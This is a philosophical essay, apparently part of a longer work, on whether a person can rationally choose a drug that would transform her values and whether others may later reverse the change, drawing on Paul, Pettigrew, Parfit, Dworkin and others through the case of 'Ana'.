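In her talk, Paul describes a woman who has no children, loves her life and thinks of herself as essentially child-free. Suppose all the research showed that she would be far happier as a parent, judged by the preferences she would have then. If she should maximise her future satisfaction, she should replace her present self with that parent. Paul finds something alienating in this. Yet if the woman consults only her present preferences, she ignores the best evidence about how her life would go.

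The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit was a forerunner of Paul. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who put off having children because he did not want to become boring, as all his friends had. Eventually he had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. On whether he chose rightly, she writes, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

Ullmann-Margalit had first set out the problem two decades earlier in *Opting*. There, "opting" means making a decision that changes the core of a person's beliefs and desires and cannot be taken back, while knowing that it is such a decision. The person also continues to compare her life with the one she rejected. One of the paper's tentative examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry.

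On the usual account, a rational choice is the one that best satisfies a person's desires given her beliefs. Opting, Ullmann-Margalit's term for making a decision that transforms the chooser, changes both, so what was rational for her before may not be rational afterward. Ullmann-Margalit calls this a change of "rationality base". The chooser knows that her base will change, but she can't know what the new one will be like, and she has only her present one to choose with. Ullmann-Margalit argues that a choice can be irrational only if there is also a rational way to make it, and here there may be none, so she does not conclude that people who opt are irrational.

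She even suggests that the idea of going back on such a decision may be meaningless, because the person who made it no longer exists in the relevant sense. This claim is too strong in Ana's case, because her doctor has an antidote.

The break between the old base and the new one may also be less complete than Ullmann-Margalit supposes. In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) objects to treating a person's deepest commitments as if they were the axioms of a deductive system, which nothing within the system can challenge. People often lose faith in communism or kibbutz life because of its results, and only then question its foundations. They judge those results by other things they care about. Ana can do some of this in advance, using standards the drug would not change, such as keeping her promises.

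Ullmann-Margalit advises breaking a big decision into small reversible ones. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes the same strategy as testing the waters. It suits cases where the trial mostly supplies information. Small doses of Ana's drug would supply information too, but each would slightly alter the person who decides about the next, as Gandhi's pills did. She could "drift", Ullmann-Margalit's word for making a series of small decisions and seeing only in retrospect that together they settled the course of one's life.

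### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes asking whether one wants to discover who one will become, instead of whether the changed life would be better. In a passage of her book that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she says the discovery can be worth having even if the choice brings hardship or lowers one's well-being. Someone who becomes a parent for this reason has not been foolish if she finds it hard, because she didn't choose it expecting it to be easy.

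Paul's proposal gives people a reason they can have beforehand. It also explains why one person eagerly accepts a new life while another, equally sensible person declines. But wanting to discover one's future self is a present desire, so the proposal is close to Blackford's view that people choose by present values that include some openness to change. It gives a person without that curiosity no reason to accept the bite.

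Curiosity is also a poor guide to which change to choose. A drug that made Ana cruel would teach her a great deal about what it is like to be cruel. She needs some other reason to refuse it, and that reason can also help her decide about the milder drug. Other people would also bear much of the burden of her discovery. Her children might reasonably feel that her curiosity about who she would become does not justify their losing her special attention. Paul sets such moral questions aside in her talk, but anyone deciding about a moral enhancement has to consider them.

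Paul claims only that certain grounds for having a child are unavailable, not that nobody can rationally have one. She compares making such a choice to playing chess against a grandmaster. A weak player cannot work out the consequences of moving the queen, but can still follow sound general principles. Ana might follow a principle such as never taking a drug that would weaken her ties to people who depend on her.

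### Can anyone rationally choose a large moral enhancement?

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, turn Paul's account into an argument about enhancement:

1. A choice is rational, by the chooser's own values, only if she considers enough substantial information about it.
2. Nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience before having it.
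3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.

It follows that people cannot, even in principle, choose some enhancements rationally. Lyreskog and McKeown mean drastic ones, such as an IQ of 500, a mind merged with other minds, or as much empathy for all of humanity as people now feel for those close to them.

They support premise 1 with the example of a game show. A contestant must pick one of two boxes and wants the one with more money. The orange box is fluffy and makes a vague noise, and the purple box is shiny and makes a loud one. She can't tell from any of this which box has more money, so it can't be true of either box that she should pick it.

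That is right, but she would still be rational to pick one, since otherwise she goes home with nothing. Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in a paper that Ben-Menahem discusses, say the same about two identical doors, one of which hides a treasure. So a lack of information may mean only that no choice is best, not that every choice is irrational.

Unlike the contestant, Ana already knows what is in one of her boxes. Lyreskog and McKeown think that a person can rationally stay as she is, since she knows what her present life is like and what she values in it. They concede in the same note that there may be an argument against this, and there is surely a fairly strong one. If Ana had no idea how good the changed life would be, she could not say that her present life was better. She would have to rely on a general policy, such as preferring what she knows, and that policy would itself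 need defending.

Premise 2 is true by definition, because anything a person could know enough about in advance would not count as transformative. A defender of the argument must therefore show that a particular enhancement is transformative for a particular person. Paul similarly accepts that if helping to raise a brother really taught someone what it is like to be a parent, then having a child later was not transformative for her.

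Lyreskog and McKeown's best real example is the "overview effect", the change of outlook that many astronauts report after seeing the Earth from space. The experience seems to have been no less profound for later astronauts, even though dozens of others had already described it. Not everyone enjoys the aftermath. Buzz Aldrin came back from the Moon with no sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years. But these accounts show that a person can learn a lot about an experience without knowing what it is like. A candidate astronaut can find out that most people value the change and that a few suffer badly, and it would be strange to call her decision uninformed.

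For premise 3, Lyreskog and McKeown point to psychopathy. One person with the diagnosis told an interviewer that they feel emotions at between zero and two out of ten, where most people feel them at seven or eight. If such a person acquired an ordinary conscience, they would gain a new dimension of experience. An equally large step beyond the ordinary might be as hard for most people to imagine as an ordinary conscience is for that person.

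The comparison is less convincing for Ana. She already knows what it is to care about someone, and she has probably cried over a stranger in the news. The drug would make her feel this for many more people, whereas a psychopath would gain a feeling he hardly has. Still, caring about everyone might feel quite different from caring about a few people, and nobody has done it. A drug that only made her a little more patient would be far from transformative.

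So the argument probably succeeds for some extreme enhancements but doesn't apply to most proposed ones. It also concerns only whether the choice is rational by the chooser's own values. Lyreskog and McKeown allow that someone could rationally enhance herself to explore a new state of mind or to join a group that is already enhanced, though they find that enhancement's defenders rarely give such reasons. Persson and Savulescu could add that preventing a catastrophe is a reason to change, whatever the change feels like.

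Lyreskog and McKeown also reject the idea that such enhancements should be illegal because nobody can give informed consent to them. People are allowed to have children and fly to the Moon without knowing what it will be like. They recommend better support for people making the decision, similar to the groups that already exist for prospective parents.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments face a version of Ana's problem whenever they influence choices that change people. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended policies that steer people without removing any options, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Their test for a good nudge was whether it made people better off by their own judgment. Roughly, a nudge passes if a person with plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no lapses in reasoning would afterwards be glad of it.

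The test works well for the menu, because most diners already want to be healthy. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) considers the test clear enough when a nudge helps people get what they already wanted or overcome a weakness they regret. He acknowledges that it is ambiguous when they would be content with either result, or when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

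Paul and Sunstein took up such cases in a 2019 working paper, and in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) they conclude that for transformative experiences the test may not single out one policy, because people might be happy either way. Suppose a health service could give Ana's drug to every adult who does not opt out, or only to those who ask for it. Both policies would pass the test, because under the first most people would take the drug and be glad, and under the second few would take it and the rest would be glad they hadn't.

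Paul and Sunstein suggest that looking at people's welfare might settle such cases, though they see serious difficulties in comparing very different goods. In *Deciding to Opt*, Sunstein (2023) also argues that when preferences depend on the choice, a person should ask which option would make her life better. He lists pleasure, purpose and "psychological richness" (varied experiences that can change one's outlook) as relevant.

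This helps when one life is plainly miserable, and it might help Ana if the drug turned out to make people lonely. But a person could be about equally happy and purposeful in two lives and believe in only one of them that a parent should put her children first. And the main reason for a moral enhancement is usually to benefit other people. A policy based only on Ana's welfare would leave out the strangers she would help and the children who would see less of her.

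One solution is to require approval both before and after the change. That rules out giving Ana the drug without her agreement, since she objects beforehand. But Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that this requirement still allows some bad choices. Suppose a man values a future as a parent at 128 and a future without children at 120. If he becomes a parent, his values will change, and he will value the parent's life at only 12 and the childless one at 8. He prefers parenthood now and would still prefer it afterwards, so the choice meets the requirement. Yet he would be giving up a life he would continue to value at 120 for one he would value at 12. The requirement allows this because it depends only on which life he prefers at each time, and not on how much he would value each life while living it.

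### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's solution treats a person choosing for her whole life rather like a committee choosing for its members. Each of her selves at different times scores the life she would lead. She gives each self a weight, multiplies its score by the weight, and adds up the results. With one present self, one later self, and weights that sum to 1:

Value of an outcome = (weight on present self × its score) + (weight on later self × its score)

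Only the selves who would exist in a life score it. If the man above puts three quarters of the weight on his present self, becoming a parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. If he remains childless, his values stay the same and every self gives that life 120, so he should remain childless, as most people would have thought.

Let *a* be the weight Ana puts on her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − *a*. If she takes the drug, her present self scores that life at 5 and her later self at 9. If she declines, both selves have her present values and score the life at 8.

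With the drug: 5*a* + 9(1 − *a*) = 9 − 4*a*

Without the drug: 8*a* + 8(1 − *a*) = 8

The drug scores higher only if 9 − 4*a* is greater than 8, so *a* must be below one quarter. If Ana weights her two selves equally, the drug scores 7 and she should decline it. She should accept it only if she gives her later self more than three times the weight of her present one.

The calculation omits the 3 in Ana's original table, which was her later self's score for the unchanged life, because that later self will never exist if Ana declines the drug. Leaving it out makes a large difference. If it counted, declining would be worth 8*a* + 3(1 − *a*), and taking the drug would score higher whenever *a* was below two thirds, including when the two selves had equal weight. Pettigrew's rule seems right here, since Ana can hardly owe anything to a woman she never becomes.

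A post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, gives a reason to give the later self some weight. Someone who loves Disney World now, and considers only that love, would pay a high price for a pass that becomes valid when she is 80, even if she expects to have no interest in it by then. Choosing only by one's future values has the opposite fault, and leads the child-free woman to replace herself with a contented parent.

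### Who sets the weights?

In Pettigrew's account, the present self decides how much weight to give the values of her past, present and future selves, within limits. She must normally give every self some weight, because she is choosing for all of them. She may owe more weight to a self who made sacrifices for her, or to one whom the decision will especially affect. Beyond that, she may favour the selves she identifies with or treat them all alike. If she finds a self's values morally abhorrent, she may ignore that self completely. Gandhi, offered a pill that would make him a murderer, may therefore ignore the values he would have after taking it.

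These limits leave Ana free to reach either answer. She could give the impartial woman a tenth of the weight on the grounds that she doesn't recognise herself in her, or nine tenths on the grounds that the woman will have to live with the result. The exception for abhorrent values also depends on what the present self finds abhorrent, so the segregationist could use it to ignore a later self who believed in racial equality.

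Counting every year of life equally would set *a* without leaving the choice to Ana. Oddly, though, her decision would then depend on her age, even with the same drug and the same underlying scores. If she is 40 and expects to live to 80, *a* is one half and she should decline. If she is 16, *a* is one fifth, the drug's weighted score is 8.2, and she should take it. Perhaps young people do have more reason to be open to change, since they have less invested in who they are. But this rule makes the case for changing a person's values strongest when she has had the least time to test her current ones.

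The weights may differ after the change, and Pettigrew thinks a nudge is legitimate only if the sum favours it both before and after. Suppose Ana takes the drug and afterwards gives her past self a third of the weight. The changed life then scores about 7.7, still below 8. She could prefer her new life by her new values and yet conclude, when she also counts her past values, that she should not have taken the drug. Rational irreversibility, as Agar describes it, does not obviously rule out this kind of regret.

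Many people have never decided how much weight to give their later selves, even in decisions about saving for a pension. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge such people only if it has strong evidence that the weights they would choose favour the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' ends for them. He does not think their later endorsement removes this objection, because the wrong lies in someone so powerful doing the shaping.

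### Do the scores share a scale?

All these sums treat a point on Ana's present scale as equal to a point on her later one. Doubling her later self's scores would change their results without changing what either self prefers.

| Later self's scores (without drug, with drug) | The drug wins if the weight on the present self is below |
|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 0.25 |
| 6 and 18 (doubled) | 0.77 |
| 1.5 and 4.5 (halved) | never |
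| 5 and 11 (two points added to each) | 0.50 |

The same difficulty affects another of Pettigrew's examples, in which a childless man scores being a parent at 8 and staying childless at 12, but would score being a parent at 128 once he had a child. If he gives three quarters of the weight to his present self and the rest to his future self, parenthood scores 38, well above 12. It scores higher unless he gives his present self nearly 97% of the weight. The result depends almost entirely on the 128, so that number needs justifying as well as the preference behind it. Otherwise, taking a drug could come out ahead in any such calculation if the drug made people wildly enthusiastic about their new lives.

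Scoring each life out of ten, as in Ana's table, prevents arbitrarily large scores but does not solve the problem. It assumes that the best life by her earlier values counts as much as the best life by her later values. That may be fair to both selves, but it is a decision about fairness rather than a measurement.

Pettigrew's own proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the "matching intervals solution", is to scale the two selves' scores to each other. The natural way to do this is to find things that both selves value equally. If Ana cares just as much about avoiding toothache before and after the drug, the gap between her scores for a year with toothache and a year without it could serve as a common unit. She would also need a common level, because adding two points to both of her later self's scores changes the result without changing any gap. The more the drug changes, the fewer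 fixed points she will have. On the drug, Ana might think her own toothache trivial beside a stranger's hunger, and it would be hard to say whether the pain mattered less to her or everything else mattered more.

Paul doubts that such comparisons will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare, which suggests that comparisons within one life are hard to make. She also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests must be balanced, whereas Paul wants to see her future selves as herself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws the same parallel but is more hopeful. It suggests that choosing for a future self and dividing resources between people might have a common solution, because both require comparing minds that have no access to each other. People make rough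 comparisons between others every day, for instance when they give the last seat on a bus to whoever seems more tired. Ana can probably compare her present and later selves about as well, which would be enough to reject a drug that slightly pleased her later self and horrified her present one, but not to decide whether *a* is above or below one quarter.

### Working towards a value instead of swallowing it

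Paul, Ullmann-Margalit and Pettigrew all describe someone facing a single choice that will change her values. In *Aspiration* (2018), the American philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people usually come to care about new things gradually rather than through a single decision. A student signs up for a classical music course, for example, because she suspects there is something in the music that she can't yet hear. She gets bored, promises herself a treat for listening to the end, and goes back the next week.

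Callard calls this aspiration. The aspiring student knows that her present reason is inadequate and expects a better understanding to replace it. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person does not yet fully grasp. The student can't yet act on a full appreciation of music, but she isn't acting only on her old desires either, since a student who wanted only the treat or a good grade would see nothing missing in her attitude.

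If this is right, Ana does not have to choose between her present values and her later ones. Suppose that when she reads about a famine, she sometimes feels that her ordinary indifference must be a mistake. She could spend a day a week at a refugee centre, get to know the families there, and increase her donations as she saw what they achieved. She would keep her old attachments while the new concern grew, and could use each to correct the other. She might find that she could help far more people than she had thought without missing her daughter's birthday. Or she might stop because she decided that complete impartiality was not what had attracted her.

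With the drug, Ana would instead wake up with the new values, having done nothing to test or understand them. Speed alone should not matter much, as Varelius argued about Kelly and Larry, and a slow-acting drug would be no better if Ana merely waited for it to work. Aspiration differs because the person's growing understanding of the value guides the change.

A drug could still play a part. According to Lyreskog and McKeown, Brian Earp distinguishes two ways of using psychedelics for moral enhancement. Someone may take the drug without preparation and let it produce the change, or may first learn from experienced people what is likely to happen and use the drug as an aid. The second is closer to what Callard's student does. If a single dose let Ana feel for one day what she already half believed about strangers, she could think about the experience after the drug wore off, with her old values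 intact.

Aspiration can go wrong too. A recruit to a cult may feel that he has partly grasped something profound in its teaching, work at it sincerely for years, and end up worse. The teaching contained nothing profound, and his growing commitment made this harder to see. So neither gradual effort nor later approval guarantees that the new values are good. But gradual effort gives a person more chances to notice that the new values are not good while he still has other values to judge them by.

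It also has to start from something the person already values. In the original table, Ana gives the changed life a 5 because of the good she would do in it, and that may be enough reason for her to spend a day at the refugee centre. She has a reason to go back if she finds that the families there matter to her more than she expected. But if she feels only that she would rather be at home, she has no reason yet to take a drug that would make her feel otherwise.

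## Must others respect a refusal to be changed back?

Suppose Ana takes the drug after all. A year later her husband and children want her back as she was, her doctor has the antidote, and Ana refuses it. Her husband could easily slip it into her coffee. The case against doing so runs:

1. Competent adults may refuse interventions on their minds, even when refusing is bad for them.
2. Ana is a competent adult while she is on the drug.
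3. Giving her the antidote would be an intervention on her mind.
4. So it would be wrong to give it to her without her consent.

None of these premises concerns how Ana got her values, so the conclusion would be the same if a stranger had put the drug in her drink. The police could arrest him, but nobody would be allowed to undo what he did without Ana's consent, which the drug would have made her unwilling to give. A thief has to return a stolen car because its owner wants it back, but Ana is the only person who could be given her old values back, and she does not want them.

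A change that is technically reversible can therefore be permanent in practice. Ana could have refused the drug last year and can refuse the antidote now, because a right to refuse protects the values she has when she is asked. A company that sold the drug as "fully reversible" would mislead its customers, even though the claim is chemically accurate.

The first premise is widely accepted. Focquaert and Schermer, for instance, hold that respect for persons rules out direct interventions without consent. But a right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right to receive it. If Ana's new outlook depended on a daily pill, her doctor could stop prescribing it without forcing anything on her, much as Denys switched off the stimulator of a patient who begged him to leave it on.

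The second premise is easier to dispute. Ana passes the usual test of capacity, since she can understand and weigh her options. But so do some patients with severe anorexia who refuse food because being thin matters more to them than staying alive. Jacinta Tan and colleagues (2006) interviewed such patients and suggested that values arising from an illness might undermine competence even when understanding is intact. Perhaps values arising from a drug could do the same.

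Doctors have independent reasons for calling anorexia an illness, including how many people it kills. Ana is healthy, and her family's main complaint is that she cares too much about strangers. Calling that concern a symptom would settle a moral disagreement by diagnosing one side. Soviet psychiatrists did this to dissidents, whose supposed symptoms included "reformist delusions".

### Are the new values her own?

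Ana's husband might say that her refusal is not really hers, because it comes from values that the drug produced.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would probably disagree. According to *Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (2018), he holds that a person is responsible for an action if the desires that move her are the ones she wants to be moved by. A reluctant smoker wants a cigarette but wishes this desire did not move him. Ana has no such conflict, since she wants to help strangers and is glad that she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls properties like this "snapshot" properties, because they depend only on how things are at one moment. An object's weight is an example, since it doesn't matter how the object came to have it.

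Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a case in which the history of a person's values does seem to matter. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after careful thought about her life, that other things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works like Ann, loves it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. By Frankfurt's test, her devotion to philosophy is as much her own as Ann's is, and Frankfurt seems to have accepted results of this kind. But most people feel that the dean has imposed his own priorities on Beth.

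Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, explains two attempts to capture that feeling. Mele's rule is that a person does not have a value autonomously if it arose in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life and she can no longer get rid of it. Mele makes exceptions if she arranged the bypassing herself, or if she has, or once had, attitudes of her own that would support the new value. So if Ana had already felt guilty about ignoring the poor when the stranger drugged her, her new concern might still count as hers.

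John Christman's original test was whether the person approved of how the value developed, or would have approved had she paid attention to it, without being irrational or deceiving herself. He later replaced this with whether she would feel alienated from the value if she reflected on it and its history now. Weimer objects that her answer would depend on the mind she has now. Beth, for example, might well be grateful to the dean if she learned what he did.

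| Test of whether a value is one's own | Ana, who chose the drug | Beth, whom the dean had brainwashed |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she identifies with it now | Yes | Yes |
| Mele: it did not bypass her control, or she arranged for it to, or she can still shed it | Yes | No |
| Christman's first test: she approved, or would have approved, of how it developed | Yes | No |
| Christman's later test: knowing its history, she would not feel alienated from it | Probably | Probably |

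Whether someone chose the change therefore matters on the tests that look at its origin. For example, *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses another pair of Mele's characters, Chuck and Sally, who both kill without regret. Chuck was once uneasy about his cruelty and deliberately trained himself to enjoy it. Sally was kind until someone tampered with her mind overnight and gave her murderous values.

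A value that someone chose can still stop being her own. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who makes herself dependent on heroin to study addiction first-hand. She later decides that this is too dangerous and finds that she cannot stop. Weimer adds a second researcher who could give up the drug if she decided to, but whose addiction prevents her from ever thinking sensibly about whether she should. He concludes that for a value to be her own, a person must be able to recognise when she has reason to reconsider it and to act on what she decides. On this view, Martin Luther's convictions could be his own even though he could not abandon them on the day he defended them, but not if he had been unable to take in proof that the biblical passages behind them were forged.

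Two questions seem better for Ana's family to ask than where her values came from. If her husband shows her that their son has stopped eating, can she see that this bears on how she spends her time? If she came to think that the drug was a mistake, could she bring herself to take the antidote? If the answer to both is yes, she is in much the same position as anyone else with strong convictions.

She also needs to know what is influencing her. In *Moral Enhancement, Self-Governance, and Resistance*, Huang imagines Andy, who gives every laboratory in his city permission to experiment on him without telling him. One of them secretly gives him a substance that makes him more altruistic, and he believes his kindness comes from his own deliberation. Huang doubts that Andy is the author of his choices, even though he agreed to the experiments, because he cannot examine an influence he does not know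 about. She calls the ability to examine and rationally resist such influences "freedom of resistance". Ana knows exactly what she took, so she has at least the information she would need to examine its influence.

Even if a value fails all these tests, it does not follow that anyone may remove it. In the 1970s, some American parents paid "deprogrammers" to abduct their adult children from new religious groups and break down their beliefs. The parents may have been right that the groups had manipulated their children. But an adult who acquired her religion through manipulation can still refuse to be locked in a motel room until she gives it up.

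Focquaert and Schermer, like the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, draw a distinction that explains this. "Autonomy" can mean the ability to govern oneself by one's own convictions, which Mele and Christman are trying to define, or the right to make decisions about one's own life, whatever one's reasons. Beth may have lost some of the first and kept all of the second. The origin of her values affects whether she deserves praise for her long hours and what the dean owes her, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to control her mind.

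### Consent that comes afterwards

If Beth forgives the dean, was it all right for him to change her?

John Rawls thought others need not respect a refusal to be changed back, so he dismissed the later endorsement of the psychiatrist's patient. In the version from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a psychological process would convert two people of sound mind to each other's religious or philosophical beliefs. Rawls allows paternalism only where someone's reason or will has plainly failed, and even then the person's own settled aims should guide it.

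The two people swap beliefs, so each ends up endorsing the beliefs the other started with. If their later approval justified the treatment, it would also justify treating them again to swap the beliefs back.

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that consent given after an act can still matter morally. He distinguishes it from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You may be glad he did it and still want him to pay for the bag. For Chwang, to consent is to "not mind" in the specific sense of giving up any claim to compensation. You can do this before or after the act, even if you don't want the act to happen at all. His most convincing case comes from John Stuart Mill. An official sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, has no time to warn him, and pulls him back. The man will almost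 certainly not mind once he learns that the bridge is unsafe.

This explains how Ana could be delighted with her new values and still want the stranger who drugged her sent to prison. It also means she has something to offer him, since she can decide not to sue. But the state could prosecute him anyway because of what he did to her and might do to others.

Chwang's view of brainwashing is close to Rawls's. The man on the bridge uses his own judgement when he decides he doesn't mind, but brainwashing produces consent by bypassing a person's rational processes. Chwang therefore thinks the brainwashed person's consent has no force, and he says her opinion from before the brainwashing surely counts for more. He admits he has no full account of which ways of producing consent are legitimate, and ordinary upbringing has to count as one of them.

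Without some such restriction, later consent would excuse almost anyone who used the drug on someone else, and whoever changed Ana last would have her consent. The stranger could reasonably expect Ana not to mind, because the drug itself would cause her not to. Her husband could then slip her the antidote and reasonably expect her not to mind that either, once her old values returned.

Chwang's remark about the earlier opinion suggests a more serious argument for reversing an imposed change. If Beth's opinion before the brainwashing counts for more than her opinion after it, perhaps we should restore the Beth who held it. I find this quite persuasive if the crime is discovered the next morning. Beth would have built nothing on her new values yet, and a day earlier she would have begged to be rescued. After ten years, she would have chosen her friends, her work and perhaps a husband by those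 values, and taking them away would do to her much of what the dean did the first time. The argument from competence, however, applies equally to both cases. To justify treating her on the first morning, one would have to add that a competent refusal has less authority when someone else has just caused it. That might justify briefly postponing any permanent decision. But it is hard to say how long the delay should last, and a rule that let relatives decide would be easy to abuse.

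### Holding someone to her earlier ideals

Ana chose to take the drug, so she could have planned for her refusal. She could have made her husband promise to give her the antidote after a year, whatever she said by then.

The best-known case of this kind comes from *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks for her consent as only his later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

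Parfit thinks the wife may reasonably feel that she cannot give in. This is puzzling, because we normally think that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. If I make you promise not to give me cigarettes, you can ignore my pleading because craving clouds my judgement. But the Russian's judgement is clear, and he has simply changed his mind. Parfit argues that a person's survival consists largely in links of memory, intention and character, which can weaken. If they weaken enough, the wife may regard her promise as one she made to a young man who is no longer there to release her, much like a promise to someone who has died.

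Ordinary people seem to think similarly. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer* cites research by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, who found that damage to someone's moral capacities was the strongest predictor of whether others saw a change of identity. But relatives who say "she's not the same person" do not usually mean that she is no longer married or no longer owns her house.

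Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, takes literally the idea that the middle-aged Russian is a different self, and finds that it defeats the young man's plan. Parfit holds that a person can bind only himself by a promise. The estates would then be the older self's inheritance, and the young man had no right to sign them away. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so perhaps she is no longer bound by her younger self's promise. She may even be a widow, since the man she married would be gone, and wedding vows end with death. Beck also points out that the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. If those links leave his wife partly bound, they presumably leave him partly entitled to release her.

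Ana's promise faces the same difficulty. If she is the same person after taking the drug, she can tell her husband to forget the agreement. If she is someone else, the earlier Ana had no authority to decide what happens to the later Ana's mind. Bringing the later Ana into existence on certain terms would not give the earlier one that authority, just as parents cannot have a child on the condition that the child later undergo brain surgery.

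The Russian's wife also has a much easier task than Ana's husband, because she can keep her promise by refusing to sign a document, while he would have to drug someone who was telling him to stop. Parfit's case gives him a fairly good reason to refuse to help the changed Ana with projects her earlier self would have hated, such as giving away the children's savings, but much less reason to use force.

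### Dementia and psychosis

Doctors do sometimes follow a person's earlier instructions against her present wishes, most often when she has lost capacities she used to have.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease who enjoys peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and paints much the same picture again and again. He supposes that when she was well she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. He argues that doctors should let her die. In his view, people have "experiential" interests in enjoying themselves and "critical" interests in their lives going well by their own convictions. Margo can no longer form or act on such convictions, so he thinks her earlier ones should decide whether she is treated.

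The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this sacrifices a contented woman to a plan she no longer understands or cares about. The healthy Margo might have been wrong about what dementia would be like, and she can no longer revise her instructions. Dresser also doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin does about giving their lives an overall shape.

Chwang has similar doubts about ending the life of a mildly senile man who once asked for this but now wants to live. He also imagines a creature that is confused for its whole life except for five lucid minutes. While confused, it happily wears a red hat. In the lucid minutes, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. It isn't obvious that others should obey that order.

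Dresser's worries apply to Ana, who could not fully know when she signed what life on the drug would be like. Dworkin's argument doesn't support her husband either. Dworkin gives the earlier Margo authority because the present Margo has lost the capacity to run her life by convictions. Ana runs her life by strong convictions, so on his account of autonomy her present wishes should have authority. English law is similar. An advance decision has no effect while the patient still has capacity, and it can only refuse treatment, whereas Ana's agreement would require it.

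Psychiatric agreements come closer, because they do authorise treatment over a later refusal. For example, someone with bipolar disorder may ask doctors, while she is well, to admit her to hospital when she next becomes manic, even if she objects. Such agreements are often called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens.

Focquaert and Schermer wrote that autonomy includes being free to withdraw from an intervention one no longer rationally endorses. For example, someone in therapy for her temper can stop going if she feels she is losing her spontaneity. The legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw replied that being unable to withdraw sometimes serves a person's autonomy better. Ulysses would have drowned if his sailors had untied him when he changed his mind. Similarly, an instant cure for addiction might be better than a gradual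 one that the addict could abandon halfway. A reckless driver who hears a crash victim speak may be changed immediately and be unable to undo the change, even if he finds it inconvenient, but nobody thinks he has lost his autonomy.

Shaw's test is whether a person can resist a change through their own moral reasoning. The driver could have resisted if he had found the victim's case unconvincing. A drug provides no reasons, so Shaw would require the recipient to reflect on it and agree both beforehand and afterwards.

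Focquaert and Schermer reply with the two meanings of autonomy. Treating a patient under a Ulysses contract may restore her ability to govern herself, but it overrides her right to decide. They think the contract justifies this because she agreed to it while competent and the doctors act on it when she no longer is, "due to mental illness". Many patients agree. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the UK, and 82% of the 565 who explained their views supported such agreements. Most supporters' main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell.

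Ana's thinking is not distorted in that way. She will not come out of an episode horrified to find that she has spent the family's savings. She may well be horrified if she takes the antidote, but someone with the values she has on the drug would be equally horrified at what the antidote had done.

### A trial with an agreed end

So none of these precedents quite covers the trial that would best suit a cautious person, in which Ana spends a year on the drug and some months on the antidote before making her final choice. She would agree to this beforehand, and the question is whether anyone may hold her to it once she no longer wants the antidote.

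The case for enforcing Ana's original decision begins with the fact that everyone expected her to refuse later. Like the manic patient who signs a contract, Ana is guarding against a refusal she can predict. Her refusal a year later is therefore not new information, unless she can point to something she did not foresee. Simon Gaus, commenting on Focquaert and Schermer's paper, gives a further reason to let the original decision stand. Focquaert and Schermer had praised gradual treatments because people can consent to each step. Gaus replies that the later decisions will partly result from the earlier steps, whereas someone who decides about the whole package in advance knows that the changes have not influenced any part of the decision. In Ana's case, the package could include the antidote.

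Enforcement would also make the trial worth having. By her present values, Ana scores her unchanged life at 8 and life on the drug at 5. Suppose the 5 is an average. There is a one in five chance that life on the drug would deserve a 9, by those same values, once she knew what it was like, and a four in five chance that it would deserve only a 4. If she is sure to return to her old values with a clear memory of the year, she can go back on the drug in the first case and stay off it in the second:

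Value of a trial with certain reversal = (0.2 × 9) + (0.8 × 8) = 8.2

| Ana's choice | Value by her present values |
|---|---|
| Decline the drug | 8.0 |
| Trial with certain reversal | 8.2 |
| Trial with a 90% chance that she refuses reversal | 5.3 |

These figures leave out the trial year, which could easily be bad enough to outweigh the 0.2 she gains. They are also right only if she can judge the year accurately from memory. Still, they show why someone curious about the drug might *want* others to hold her to the agreement. She should not start the trial if she thinks they won't.

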